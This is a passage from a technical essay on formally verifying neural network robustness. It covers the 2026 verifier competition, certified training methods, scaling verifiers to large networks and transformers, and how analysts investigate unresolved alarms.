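The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won again, in results the organisers presented in July. A new tool, vibecheck, came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. PyRAT came third and NeuralSAT fourth.

The organisers also entered a simple baseline called SuperSimple. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if all three fail. It never splits a problem into cases and ran without a graphics processor, yet it came ninth, ahead of four tools, three of which use some form of splitting. The ranking partly reflects coverage, because SuperSimple entered every benchmark and those four did not. Even so, the result suggests that a single pass of linear bounds settles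 a fair number of the problems and that branch and bound matters mainly for the rest.

A better estimate of what remains comes from work on a new benchmark for that competition. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University used certified training to produce six image classifiers that are relatively easy to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, including the easy ones. The time limit was 1,000 seconds per image, about ten times the competition's limit for image benchmarks.

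| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No verdict after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
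| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 (5%) ran out of time and ended without a verdict. Running these 2,994 one after another would take one machine almost 35 days.

The timeouts also make it hard to compare the robustness of networks. In the first two rows, the wide network is more accurate, but its certified accuracy is almost six percentage points lower. If every timeout were a false alarm, its true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower network. The wide network may therefore be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy, but 1,000 seconds per image was not enough to determine whether it is.

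## Can networks be trained to raise fewer alarms?

Astrée reached zero alarms partly because flight-control programmers already avoided the features of C that an analyser cannot handle well. Developers of neural networks do not write the weights by hand, but they can use certified training to produce a network that a chosen verifier can analyse well. Unlike coding rules, which mostly restrict how programmers express a calculation, certified training also changes what the network computes and usually makes it less accurate.

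### Putting the verifier in the training loop

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on an example. If f_y is the score of the correct label and the other scores are fᵢ, the usual loss is

log(1 + Σ exp(fᵢ − f_y)).

Certified training replaces each difference fᵢ − f_y in the loss with the verifier's upper bound on that difference over the region around the example. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 2 on the original image. The ordinary loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.13. If interval analysis can only guarantee that the lead never falls below −1, the certified loss is log(1 + e¹), or about 1.31. The bounds come from ordinary arithmetic on the weights, so the training program can calculate how each weight affects them and adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

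This loss penalises calculations for which interval analysis gives wide bounds, such as subtracting two large and nearly equal quantities, as in x − x. Training with it also leaves fewer undecided ReLUs for branch and bound to split. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, estimated how many ReLUs switch state within the region around an image of a digit, and found about a third as many after interval training as after a strong method of training against attacks.

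Training is unstable if it starts with the full region, so developers enlarge the region gradually. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) increased ε from 0 to 2/255 over 80 of the 160 passes through the CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Mixing attacks and bounds

In the two-label example, suppose an attack finds an image in the region for which the correct label leads by only 1. The loss on that image is about 0.31, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 1.31. Adversarial training uses the lower figure and produces accurate networks, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Because interval training uses the higher figure, it penalises the network for imprecision in the analysis as well as for real weaknesses.

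The hybrid methods fall between the two. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

De Palma set α to 0.004 for ε = 2/255 and to 0.5 for ε = 8/255, which would give losses of 0.317 and 0.813 in the example. SABR instead runs an attack and applies interval analysis to a small box around the image that the attack found. De Palma used boxes with 1% of the full radius at ε = 2/255 and 70% at ε = 8/255.

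A hybrid loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so it cannot serve as a proof. This does not weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. A badly chosen loss can still cause more alarms.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a second network already trained adversarially. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, the new network receives an attacked image and learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for the original, while an interval loss keeps the new network easy to analyse. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the values in the teacher's second-to-last layer.

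### Where the missing accuracy goes

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10. The figures for interval training and MTL-IBP come from CTBench, which retuned older methods and tested them under the same conditions. The "competition network" is the standard-width one that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification competition. Its "survives attacks" figure counts every image for which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample.

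| ε | Training | Standard accuracy | Survives attacks | Certified accuracy | Possible false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial (De Palma's teacher) | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% | 72.1% |
| 2/255 | Intervals | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 0.1% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 3.3% |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.6% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.2% |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% | 3.3% |
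| 2/255 | Competition network | 83.5% | 72.6% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial (De Palma's teacher) | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% | 41.6% |
| 8/255 | Intervals | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% | 0.6% |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.2% | 36.4% | 35.1% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% | 0.9% |
| 8/255 | Competition network | 57.2% | 36.8% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

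De Palma ran the verifier on only the first 500 test images for the adversarially trained networks, because checking all 10,000 would have taken too long.

Interval training comes closest to Astrée's zero false alarms. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it leaves at most 11 false alarms on the 6,749 images that the network classifies correctly. But those are only 67.5% of all the images, while a network with the same architecture and ordinary training classifies 91.3% correctly.

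Using that 91.3%, we can divide the shortfall in certified accuracy into images the network now misclassifies, images on which an attack succeeds, and images for which the verifier finds neither a proof nor a counterexample.

| ε | Training | Accuracy given up | Real violations | False alarms, at most | Total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 3.0 points | 15.0 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
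| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 12.1 points | 10.8 | 3.3 | 26.2 |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 13.1 points | 36.5 | 41.6 | 91.3 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 37.6 points | 17.0 | 0.9 | 55.4 |

For AD-CERT, false alarms make up at most 13% of the shortfall at 2/255 and less than 2% at 8/255. A perfect verifier would therefore improve these results only slightly. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from accuracy that the developers gave up in training and from images on which the network really is vulnerable.

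Published scores are probably somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to compute those scores. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) repeated the tuning on separate images and got worse results for every method.

CTBench found that earlier researchers had tuned the older methods poorly, which exaggerated the progress since. In its tests, interval training reached 35.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 8/255, only half a percentage point below AD-CERT. The gains at this radius have mostly been in standard accuracy, which rose from 48.5% to 57.2% for the competition network while certified accuracy barely changed.

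SortNet does better at a radius of 8/255, with 54.8% standard and 40.4% certified accuracy. It replaces ReLU neurons with ones that sort their inputs and cannot amplify a change in them. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this radius.

Part of the shortfall may also come from the images. CTBench compared six certified training methods on 10,000 handwritten digits, with ε = 0.3. For 452 of the digits, the verifier could not prove robustness for any method's network. If the methods had failed independently, there would have been almost no such digits.

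### The paradox of certified training

Researchers have often found that training with a tighter verifier produces worse networks than training with loose interval bounds. Jovanović and colleagues called this the paradox of certified training in 2022. They attributed it to the loss, which under tighter relaxations can jump when a weight changes slightly (discontinuity) and can depend on the weights in a more complicated way (sensitivity). Both make it harder for gradient descent to find good weights.

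DeepPoly's rule for choosing the lower line of a ReLU shows how a jump arises. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and consider ReLU(x + b), where b is a bias that training can adjust:

- If b = −0.01, the input range is [−1.01, 0.99]. DeepPoly chooses slope 0, so the lower bound is 0.
- If b = 0.01, the input range is [−0.99, 1.01]. DeepPoly chooses slope 1, so the lower bound is −0.99.

Changing the bias by 0.02 moved the bound by almost 1. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, which does not indicate that a jump is nearby. The interval lower bound is 0 in both cases.

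The paradox depends on the size of the region. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's tighter linear bounds for the output. CTBench found that at 8/255, CROWN-IBP reached 32.6% certified accuracy, compared with 35.3% for intervals alone. At 2/255 it was slightly ahead, with 57.1% compared with 56.0%. Kaulen and colleagues widened that lead with better tuning. Their CROWN-IBP network reached 76.3% standard and 60.9% certified accuracy, while their interval-trained network with the highest certified accuracy reached 69.2% and 56.0%.

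CROWN-IBP can also shift gradually from linear bounds to intervals during training. Kaulen and colleagues found that training at 8/255 had to finish almost entirely on intervals, while keeping more of the linear bounds worked better at 2/255. More ReLUs are undecided at 8/255, so the tighter loss may be discontinuous at more points.

Balauca and colleagues tried to remove the jumps by smoothing the loss, but Mao and colleagues still found that intervals worked best for training. The jumps don't affect the verifier that checks the finished network, because the weights no longer change. Developers can therefore train with loose bounds and verify with tight ones, as the hybrid methods do.

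### Are interval-friendly networks too limited?

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function on a bounded region, and any error you choose, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within that error of the true range on every box in the region. This rules out the simplest version of the idea that certified training lowers accuracy because no network that intervals can analyse well computes the right function.

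Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed in 2021 that for some simple functions, no network has exact interval bounds. One is the absolute value |x|. On a very short interval from −t to t, |x| reaches its maximum at both ends. For the interval bound to be exactly t, some node in the last hidden layer must have equal values at the two ends, a different value in the middle, and an exact bound at the ends. The same must then be true of a node in the layer before, and so on back to the first layer. But each node there starts as a straight-line function of x, which cannot have equal values at both ends and a different value in the middle.

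The two theorems are compatible, because a larger network can make the error as small as we like without removing it. On [−1, 1], the two-ReLU network for |x| has interval bounds of [0, 2], although the true range is [0, 1]. We can instead cut the function into N horizontal slices of height h = 1/N and compute each slice as

h − ReLU(h − ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(−x − a)),

where a is the height at which the slice starts. The slices add up to |x| on [−1, 1]. The outer ReLU stops any slice from exceeding h, so the interval analysis can overestimate only the slice that contains the true maximum, and by no more than h/2. With 50 slices the error is never more than 0.01, but the network needs 150 ReLUs instead of two.

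So limits on what these networks can represent don't fully explain the drop in accuracy. But a suitable network may have to be much larger, and the theorem gives no reason to think that gradient descent will find it.

### Would anyone accept the price for a large model?

Training a network to be verifiable lowers its standard accuracy only slightly when the task is easy. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.1, AD-CERT reaches 99.25% standard and 98.53% certified accuracy, while ordinary training of the same architecture reaches 99.50% standard accuracy. A developer who needs proofs for a simple task could reasonably accept losing a quarter of a percentage point.

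Training networks to raise fewer false alarms is harder to justify for photographs. Even the competition network at 2/255 misclassifies 16.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 8.7% after ordinary training. Adversarial training is a stronger alternative than ordinary training, because De Palma's adversarially trained network is more accurate than the competition network (88.2%) and withstands known attacks slightly more often (73.3% against 72.6%). The competition network is better only if somebody needs a proof or expects much stronger attacks. A new attack could in principle reduce the adversarially trained network's 73.3% to almost zero, but no attack within the stated region can take the competition network below 66.0%.

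The loss of accuracy grows with the difficulty of the task. De Palma also trained networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, CC-Dist averaged 28.6% standard accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy, while an adversarially trained network reached 40.3% standard accuracy. Training took about four days on one graphics processor, and verification took about twelve days.

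In the largest attempt so far, *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. They built every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, and did not use interval bounds. Verification then takes a single run of the network, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking*. If the winning score leads the next one by m, no change to the input smaller than m/√2 can alter the answer. Like certified training, this method fits the network to a simple analysis, but it does so through the architecture as well as the loss.

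The two-billion-parameter network reached 57.0% standard accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy for changes with an ℓ₂ distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of up to 36/255. The earlier figures use a different measure of change, so they are not comparable with these. In a 224 by 224 colour image, a change of 36/255 spread evenly would alter each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level out of 255. For distances up to 1, about seven times larger, a second two-billion-parameter network reached 41.0% standard and 22.4% certified accuracy. Ordinary ImageNet classifiers exceed 85% standard accuracy.

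More data and larger networks may reduce the loss of standard accuracy that comes with such training. Without extra data, the best network of Hu and colleagues reached 85.0% standard accuracy and 73.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, again for a total change of 36/255. When they added artificially generated images and doubled the size of their network to 512 million parameters, these figures rose to 92.7% and 81.7%.

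Nobody has yet done the same for transformers. Their attention operation multiplies parts of the input by one another, so there is no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change. Researchers have designed replacements that have a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified for changes as large as those certified for convolutional networks.

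## What happens to precision as networks grow?

On a large network, a verifier may run out of time or memory, or it may finish with bounds too loose to prove the property. Researchers have made fast progress on the first problem, partly because it is easy to measure. That progress does little to tighten the bounds, so an analysis can finish on a network with millions of neurons and still return "unknown" for every region of interest.

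### Finishing the analysis

Scepter, the tool that generates a program for each architecture, completed DeepPoly on two networks where every other DeepPoly implementation that Singh and colleagues tried failed. It took about 190 seconds per image on ResNet50, which has 2.94 million neurons. On VGG-16, which has 13.6 million, it took 909 seconds against a limit of 1,000. The competition winner α,β-CROWN ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16.

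Most of Scepter's speed comes from reducing the time the GPU spends idle. In a general tool, the CPU must work out how to store the coefficients at every step of back-substitution, whereas in Scepter this is settled in advance. On the networks that both tools completed, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.7 times faster on average than auto_LiRPA, the library underlying α,β-CROWN.

Singh and colleagues write that Scepter "certifies both" of the large networks, but the regions were tiny. The table converts ε into brightness levels, assuming the usual scale on which 255 levels span 0 to 1.

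| Network | Neurons | Training | ε in brightness levels | DeepPoly time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | certified | 1 | 0.1 milliseconds |
| ConvBig | 62,464 | certified | 0.5 | 16 milliseconds |
| ResNet18 | 558,080 | certified | 0.26 | 8 seconds |
| ResNet34 | 967,680 | certified | 0.26 | 45 seconds |
| ResNet50 | 2,940,928 | adversarial | 0.01 | 190 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 13,555,712 | ordinary | 0.02 | 909 seconds |

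An ordinary image file stores brightness in whole levels. If no pixel may change by more than a hundredth of a level, the region around a stored image contains no other image that such a file could store. A proof for ResNet50 at this radius therefore covers almost none of the photographs that the network might receive. The smaller of the two radii that researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, 2/255, is about 200 times larger.

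The researchers chose the radii in the table, so these do not show the largest region that DeepPoly could handle. The radii reflect training as well as size. For a version of ConvSmall with ordinary training, Singh and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 levels, a hundredth of the radius they used for the version with certified training.

A variant of DeepPoly called BoxPoly, which skips back-substitution wherever intervals already settle a ReLU's sign, shows how much training matters. Scepter's running times on two versions of ResNet18 were:

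| Training of ResNet18 | ε in brightness levels | DeepPoly | BoxPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 0.26 | 8.0 seconds | 0.15 seconds |
| Adversarial | 0.01 | 8.4 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

DeepPoly took about the same time on both versions of the network. BoxPoly was 34 times slower on the adversarially trained version than on the other, even though its region was 25 times narrower, which suggests that intervals left far more of its ReLUs undecided. The same shortcut explains some of the fastest results in this field. GPUPoly needed 0.4 seconds per image for the certified ResNet34 with the shortcut and 492 seconds without it.

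A cleaner test of size would compare networks of different sizes with the same training. The networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition come close to this. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, α,β-CROWN failed to reach a verdict on about twice as many images for the wide network as for the standard one. The larger size reduced precision, but by much less than a switch to adversarial training would have.

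### When speed turns into proofs

A faster analysis can prove more properties if the verifier uses the time saved to split the problem. Singh and colleagues tested this on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a small drone. They ran auto_LiRPA and Scepter with the same procedure for splitting the inputs into boxes, and allowed 25 seconds per property. The procedure proved 12 properties with auto_LiRPA and all 80 with Scepter, which took at most 19 seconds on each. Scepter analyzed a median of 6.27 million boxes per second, about five times as many as auto_LiRPA.

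That jump from 12 to 80 is unusually large because most of the properties happened to need slightly more work than auto_LiRPA could do in the time allowed. On a second set of 36 control-system problems, Scepter was more than three times faster but solved only one more, 33 against 32.

Splitting the input region into smaller boxes is not yet practical for the largest networks. If every box needs its own DeepPoly pass, an hour allows 18 boxes on ResNet50 and three on VGG-16. A VGG-16 image has about 150,000 input values, so three boxes would barely change the bounds.

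### Saving memory without losing precision

Fitting an analysis into memory can also reduce precision. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing CROWN between two graphics processors. The version described earlier, which divides both the weights and the tables of coefficients, halved peak memory on a very wide network, to 13.5 gigabytes. But it uses intervals for some of the ReLUs, which loosened the bounds on deeper networks by almost 800 in the worst case.

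The second version divides only the weights. Each processor stores half of them, and the two assemble a layer's full weights just before using them and discard them right after. This cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, so the bounds were identical to the last bit. The bounds in the first version therefore got worse because of the switch to intervals, not because the network was split across two processors.

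Dividing the weights helps less once a verifier optimises slopes and splits cases, because it must then store a slope for each undecided ReLU in each case. One network that Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested has 1.5 megabytes of weights, but α,β-CROWN needed about 1.5 gigabytes to process up to 4,096 cases at once, and about 0.2 gigabytes with 512. Smaller batches keep the bounds as tight but can slow the search, leaving more properties unproved at the time limit.

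### Products of two uncertain quantities

All the networks discussed so far multiply uncertain values only by fixed weights, which linear bounds handle exactly. A transformer also multiplies uncertain values by each other.

A transformer reads its input as a sequence of tokens, such as words or patches of an image, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, lets each token collect information from the others. An attention head turns each token's list into three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value. It scores how much token i should attend to token j by multiplying the query of i by the key of j, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted average of all the values.

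If the input can vary, so can both the query and the key. Suppose x lies between a and b, and y lies between c and d. Neither x − a nor d − y is ever negative, so their product isn't either:

(x − a)(d − y) ≥ 0, which rearranges to xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

The right-hand side is linear in x and y, so its graph is a plane, and a verifier can use it in back-substitution like any other linear bound. The same argument with other pairs of ends gives one more plane above the product and two below:

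- xy ≤ cx + by − bc
- xy ≥ cx + ay − ac
- xy ≥ dx + by − bd

The first plane is too high by exactly (x − a)(d − y). This error is largest at one corner, where it equals the width of x's range times the width of y's. If both ranges double in width, the largest error quadruples. The gap in a ReLU's relaxation only doubles when its input range doubles, so products lose precision faster as uncertainty builds up through the layers.

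Queries and keys often depend on the same token, which makes the problem worse. As an extreme case, let y = x, with x between −1 and 1, so that xy = x² is never negative. The two lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Each falls to −3 at one end of the range, so neither alone is enough to prove that xy ≥ −2. Their average is −1 everywhere, which is enough. But xy ≥ −0.5 still raises a false alarm with any mixture of the two, because both planes equal −1 at x = 0.

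Earlier verifiers for transformers always used the same plane on each side. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to choose the mixture. If L₁ and L₂ are the two lower planes, the higher of the two at each point is

L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

This is a better bound than either plane alone, but it is no longer linear. The tool BuFFeT therefore replaces the ReLU with a linear lower bound of slope α, which gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. The slope has the same role as in α-CROWN, and BuFFeT optimizes it in the same way.

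Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten transformers that classify film and business reviews as positive or negative. In each of 1,400 tasks, the verifier searched for the largest change to one word's numbers that provably left the answer the same. On single-layer transformers, BuFFeT did about as well as the older method. On six-layer transformers, it verified changes up to 3.6 times as large as the older method could, and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, up to 2.7 times as large. The benefit grows with depth because a badly chosen plane widens the ranges in the next layer, where the planes fit even worse.

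These figures compare two verifiers but do not measure how close either came to the true limit. The six-layer transformers also avoided one of the usual difficulties, because Liu and colleagues trained them without dividing each token's numbers by their standard deviation. Most transformers use this division to rescale the numbers, and the standard deviation is uncertain whenever the numbers are.

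### Softmax

The softmax weight of token j is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all exponentiated scores, so each weight depends on every score. A verifier that bounds the weights one at a time does not keep track of this shared dependence.

Suppose a head attends to three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2, and each exponentiated score can be anything from 1 to 2. The weight of any token is lowest when its own exponentiated score is 1 and the other two are 2, which gives 1/5. Bounding the weights separately, the weighted average is at least

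0 + 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.6.

The true minimum is 0.75, so the property "the average is at least 0.7" would raise a false alarm.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, show how to compute the true minimum quickly. Raising one token's score always pulls the average towards that token's value, so the minimum occurs with every score at one end of its range. Tokens with low values should get their highest scores and tokens with high values their lowest. The only open question is where to put the cut-off, so three tokens need four checks:

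| Tokens given their highest score | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| none | (0 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1 |
| value 0 | (0 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 0.75 |
| values 0 and 1 | (0 + 2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8 |
| all | (0 + 2 + 4) / 6 = 1 |

The method makes 129 checks for 128 tokens, although there are 2¹²⁸ ways to set every score to the top or bottom of its range. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can get a better bound from the same information, which is a separate range for each score and a fixed number for each value.

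The effect on proof rates was large for some very small models. The first three rows of the table cover models with little besides attention, and their percentages are shares of the correctly classified images. The last three rows cover a complete transformer block, and their percentages are certified accuracy.

| Task | ε | Proved with CROWN | Proved with Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
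| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Clothing, 16 numbers per token, 2 heads | 0.02 | 9.6% | 25.2% |
| Clothing, 32 numbers per token, 4 heads | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| Small grey photographs, 32 numbers per token, 4 heads | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

For the complete blocks, the verifier computed both bounds and kept the better one. The two clothing models provide a small test of the effect of network size. The larger model was slightly more accurate (70.8% against 67.2%), but its certified accuracy was little more than half that of the smaller model.

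On some small attention models the method also beat branch and bound. In one setting it proved 50.0% of the properties in under 0.1 seconds each, while α,β-CROWN proved 29.2% with a 600-second limit. The method's exact softmax bound removed at the start the looseness that branch and bound had to make up for by splitting the problem into many cases.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also varied the number of tokens in artificial attention problems. The slack in the next table is the smallest margin that an attack found minus the margin that the verifier guaranteed, so the verifier's true error is at most the slack.

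| Tokens | Mean margin under attack | Mean guaranteed margin | Mean slack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.254 | −0.202 | 0.456 | 18.0% |
| 8 | 0.161 | −0.337 | 0.497 | 5.3% |
| 16 | 0.093 | −0.428 | 0.521 | 0.7% |
| 32 | 0.066 | −0.466 | 0.532 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.011 | −0.532 | 0.543 | 0% |

The proof rate fell to zero as the margin shrank by 96%, although the slack grew by only 19%. A verifier can therefore fail more often on longer inputs even if its bounds hardly get worse. But the effect depends on the model. Among the trained digit classifiers, the one with 49 tokens was easier to verify than the one with 16.

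### What remains after softmax

Rezazadeh and Davoodi say transformers are harder to verify than other networks because of softmax attention. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, disagrees and attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key. Ataei proves that if the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for an attention head, softmax included. If the query can vary too, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens. Once the scores can move by more than a constant amount, no efficient algorithm can find even a good approximation.

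The two results are consistent because Vertex-Softmax starts from a separate range for each score. By then, the verifier has already done the harder step of replacing the products with ranges, and has lost the links between them. Scores that share a query may not all be able to reach their worst cases at the same input. Using a fixed number for each value also ignores that the values depend on the same tokens as the scores.

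Ataei's method keeps more of these links by treating the products as extra unknowns and restricting which combinations of them are possible. Its error shrinks with the square of the input region's radius, while the error of interval bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to the radius. Suppose that changing the input within some radius can move a head's output by 1, and that both methods overestimate this by 0.2. At half the radius, the output moves by about 0.5. Interval bounds would then overestimate by about 0.1, still a fifth of the movement, and Ataei's bound would overestimate by 0.05, a tenth of the movement. Nobody has established which pattern the linear-bound verifiers for transformers follow.

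Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. On every head, the bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But each test covered one head alone and varied the numbers after the model had rescaled them. Verifying the whole model would require carrying the bounds through all 12 layers, including the rescaling and other operations in between.

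### The size of the transformers that verifiers can handle

One of the vision transformers in the annual verification competition has two blocks and about 75,000 parameters. Its weights take up 0.3 megabytes, yet Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed about a gigabyte of memory to run ten rounds of branch and bound on it.

The largest review classifier that Liu and colleagues trained has six layers of width 512, or roughly 9 million weights, not counting the table that turns words into numbers. BuFFeT can bound the whole network, but only for changes to one word at a time. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, and the verification there covered only one attention head. Some downloadable language models now have around a trillion parameters, over ten million times as many as the competition's vision transformer. Rezazadeh and Davoodi observe that research at that scale has moved to other kinds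 of assurance, such as statistical guarantees and run-time monitors.

The gap in size is one obstacle, and the change in the property being verified is another. Local robustness for a sentence covers small changes to the numbers that represent a word. The region containing these changes may include no other real word, just as the region for ResNet50 contained no other stored image. Ataei shows that for a single head and a given list of replacement words, the exact worst case can be computed even if the query varies. For a whole network, a verifier with a short list could run the model on every replacement, but the number of combinations multiplies with each additional word that may change.

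### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

For a small enough network, one can check every possible input. Suppose a transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ lists, so a proof has to be much shorter than a list of every case.

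Gross and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2024, using 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. They wrote 102 proof strategies for guaranteeing a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all possible lists, and compared the length of the proofs with the limits they gave. They shortened the proofs by working out how the network solves the task. For example, if the attention head gives most of its weight to the largest number, a proof can treat many lists together instead of checking each one.

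Shorter proofs generally gave looser limits, but proofs based on a more accurate account of how the network works gave tighter limits for their length. This is the closest anyone working on neural networks has come to what the Airbus engineers did with the table function, when they used their knowledge of the code's purpose to decide which cases to separate.

The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues called structureless errors. Any simple account of a trained network differs from the actual weights in small ways. These differences largely cancel out in practice, but they have no pattern that a short proof could use to show this. The proof has to allow for all of them pushing the output in the same wrong direction, and that allowance grows with each additional part of the network that the proof simplifies.

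## What can be done with an alarm that remains?

Better bounds, case splitting and certified training still leave some properties unproved. With ordinary code, the alarm itself is a good place to start investigating. Astrée gave the Airbus engineers a line and a range of values to trace backwards. Delmas and Souyris print one alarm in full. It is for a single subtraction whose result, from the fourth pass through the main loop onwards, may exceed the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If no setting removes a false alarm, an engineer can still prove by hand that the error is impossible in the program's real environment.

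An analyst who verifies a network has much less to go on. Suppose the score for "cat" must stay above the score for "dog" on every image in a region. The alarm is then a number such as −0.4, the verifier's lower bound on the lead of "cat" over "dog". The proof succeeds only if this bound is above zero. Some tools also supply a suspected counterexample. The analyst can look at the original photograph, but even if it clearly shows a cat, they can't tell from it how the network labels the other images in the region. The network also has no faulty line of code to correct. The usual repair is to retrain it, which changes the weights, so the analyst has to redo the proofs for all the other photographs too.

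The evidence from Coverity, Google and Microsoft on how engineers respond to alarms concerns ordinary code, so it is a weak guide to how people would interpret a number like −0.4.

### Searching for a real counterexample

The analyst can begin with an attack, because attacks are usually fast. If the attack finds an input that violates the property, the alarm is real, and a more precise verifier will not remove it.

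If the attack fails, the alarm remains unresolved. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) notes that attacks can show that counterexamples exist but never that none do. An attack tries a limited number of inputs, and most attacks choose the next input by following the slope of the scores, which may not point towards a counterexample.

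A network with one input x between 0 and 1 shows how an attack can miss. Let the correct label's lead be

1 − 2000 × [ReLU(x − 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.501) + ReLU(x − 0.502)].

The expression in brackets is zero except between 0.5 and 0.502, where it rises to 0.001 and falls back to zero. The lead is therefore 1 almost everywhere but drops to −1 at x = 0.501. Outside this interval the slope is zero, so an attack that starts there and relies on the slope can't make progress, and 100 random guesses would find the violation less than 10% of the time. A complete verifier would find it by splitting on three ReLUs.

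Airbus engineers had a similar problem when they copied suspect code into a small test program. If the alarm did not appear there, this suggested that it was false but did not prove it, because the small program might not behave exactly like the original.

### Tightening the bounds or splitting the problem

If the attack fails, the analyst can spend more computation on the proof. It makes sense to analyze every image for a few seconds first and save the long runs for images that neither the attack nor the quick analysis settled.

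The counterexample-guided refinement described earlier can also start from a simplified network. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, shrink the network by merging or removing neurons in ways that never lower its output. If the smaller network's output stays below a limit, so does the original's.

Suppose p and q are values between 0 and 1 from an earlier layer, and the output is

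ReLU(2p + q) + ReLU(p + 3q).

Merging the two neurons keeps the larger weight for each input, which gives 2 × ReLU(2p + 3q). The original output never exceeds 7, but the merged output reaches 10 when p and q are both 1. The merged network is therefore enough to prove that the output is at most 10, but not that it is at most 8. The original network gives only 7 at that input, so the counterexample is spurious, and the tool splits the merged neuron and tries again. The method cut the running time of two complete verifiers by up to 86.3% and 78.0%.

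A proof at this stage shows that the earlier alarm was false. It covers the whole region, so it is as conclusive as one found in one second. If time runs out again, the analyst still doesn't know whether the property holds.

### Shrinking the region until the proof succeeds

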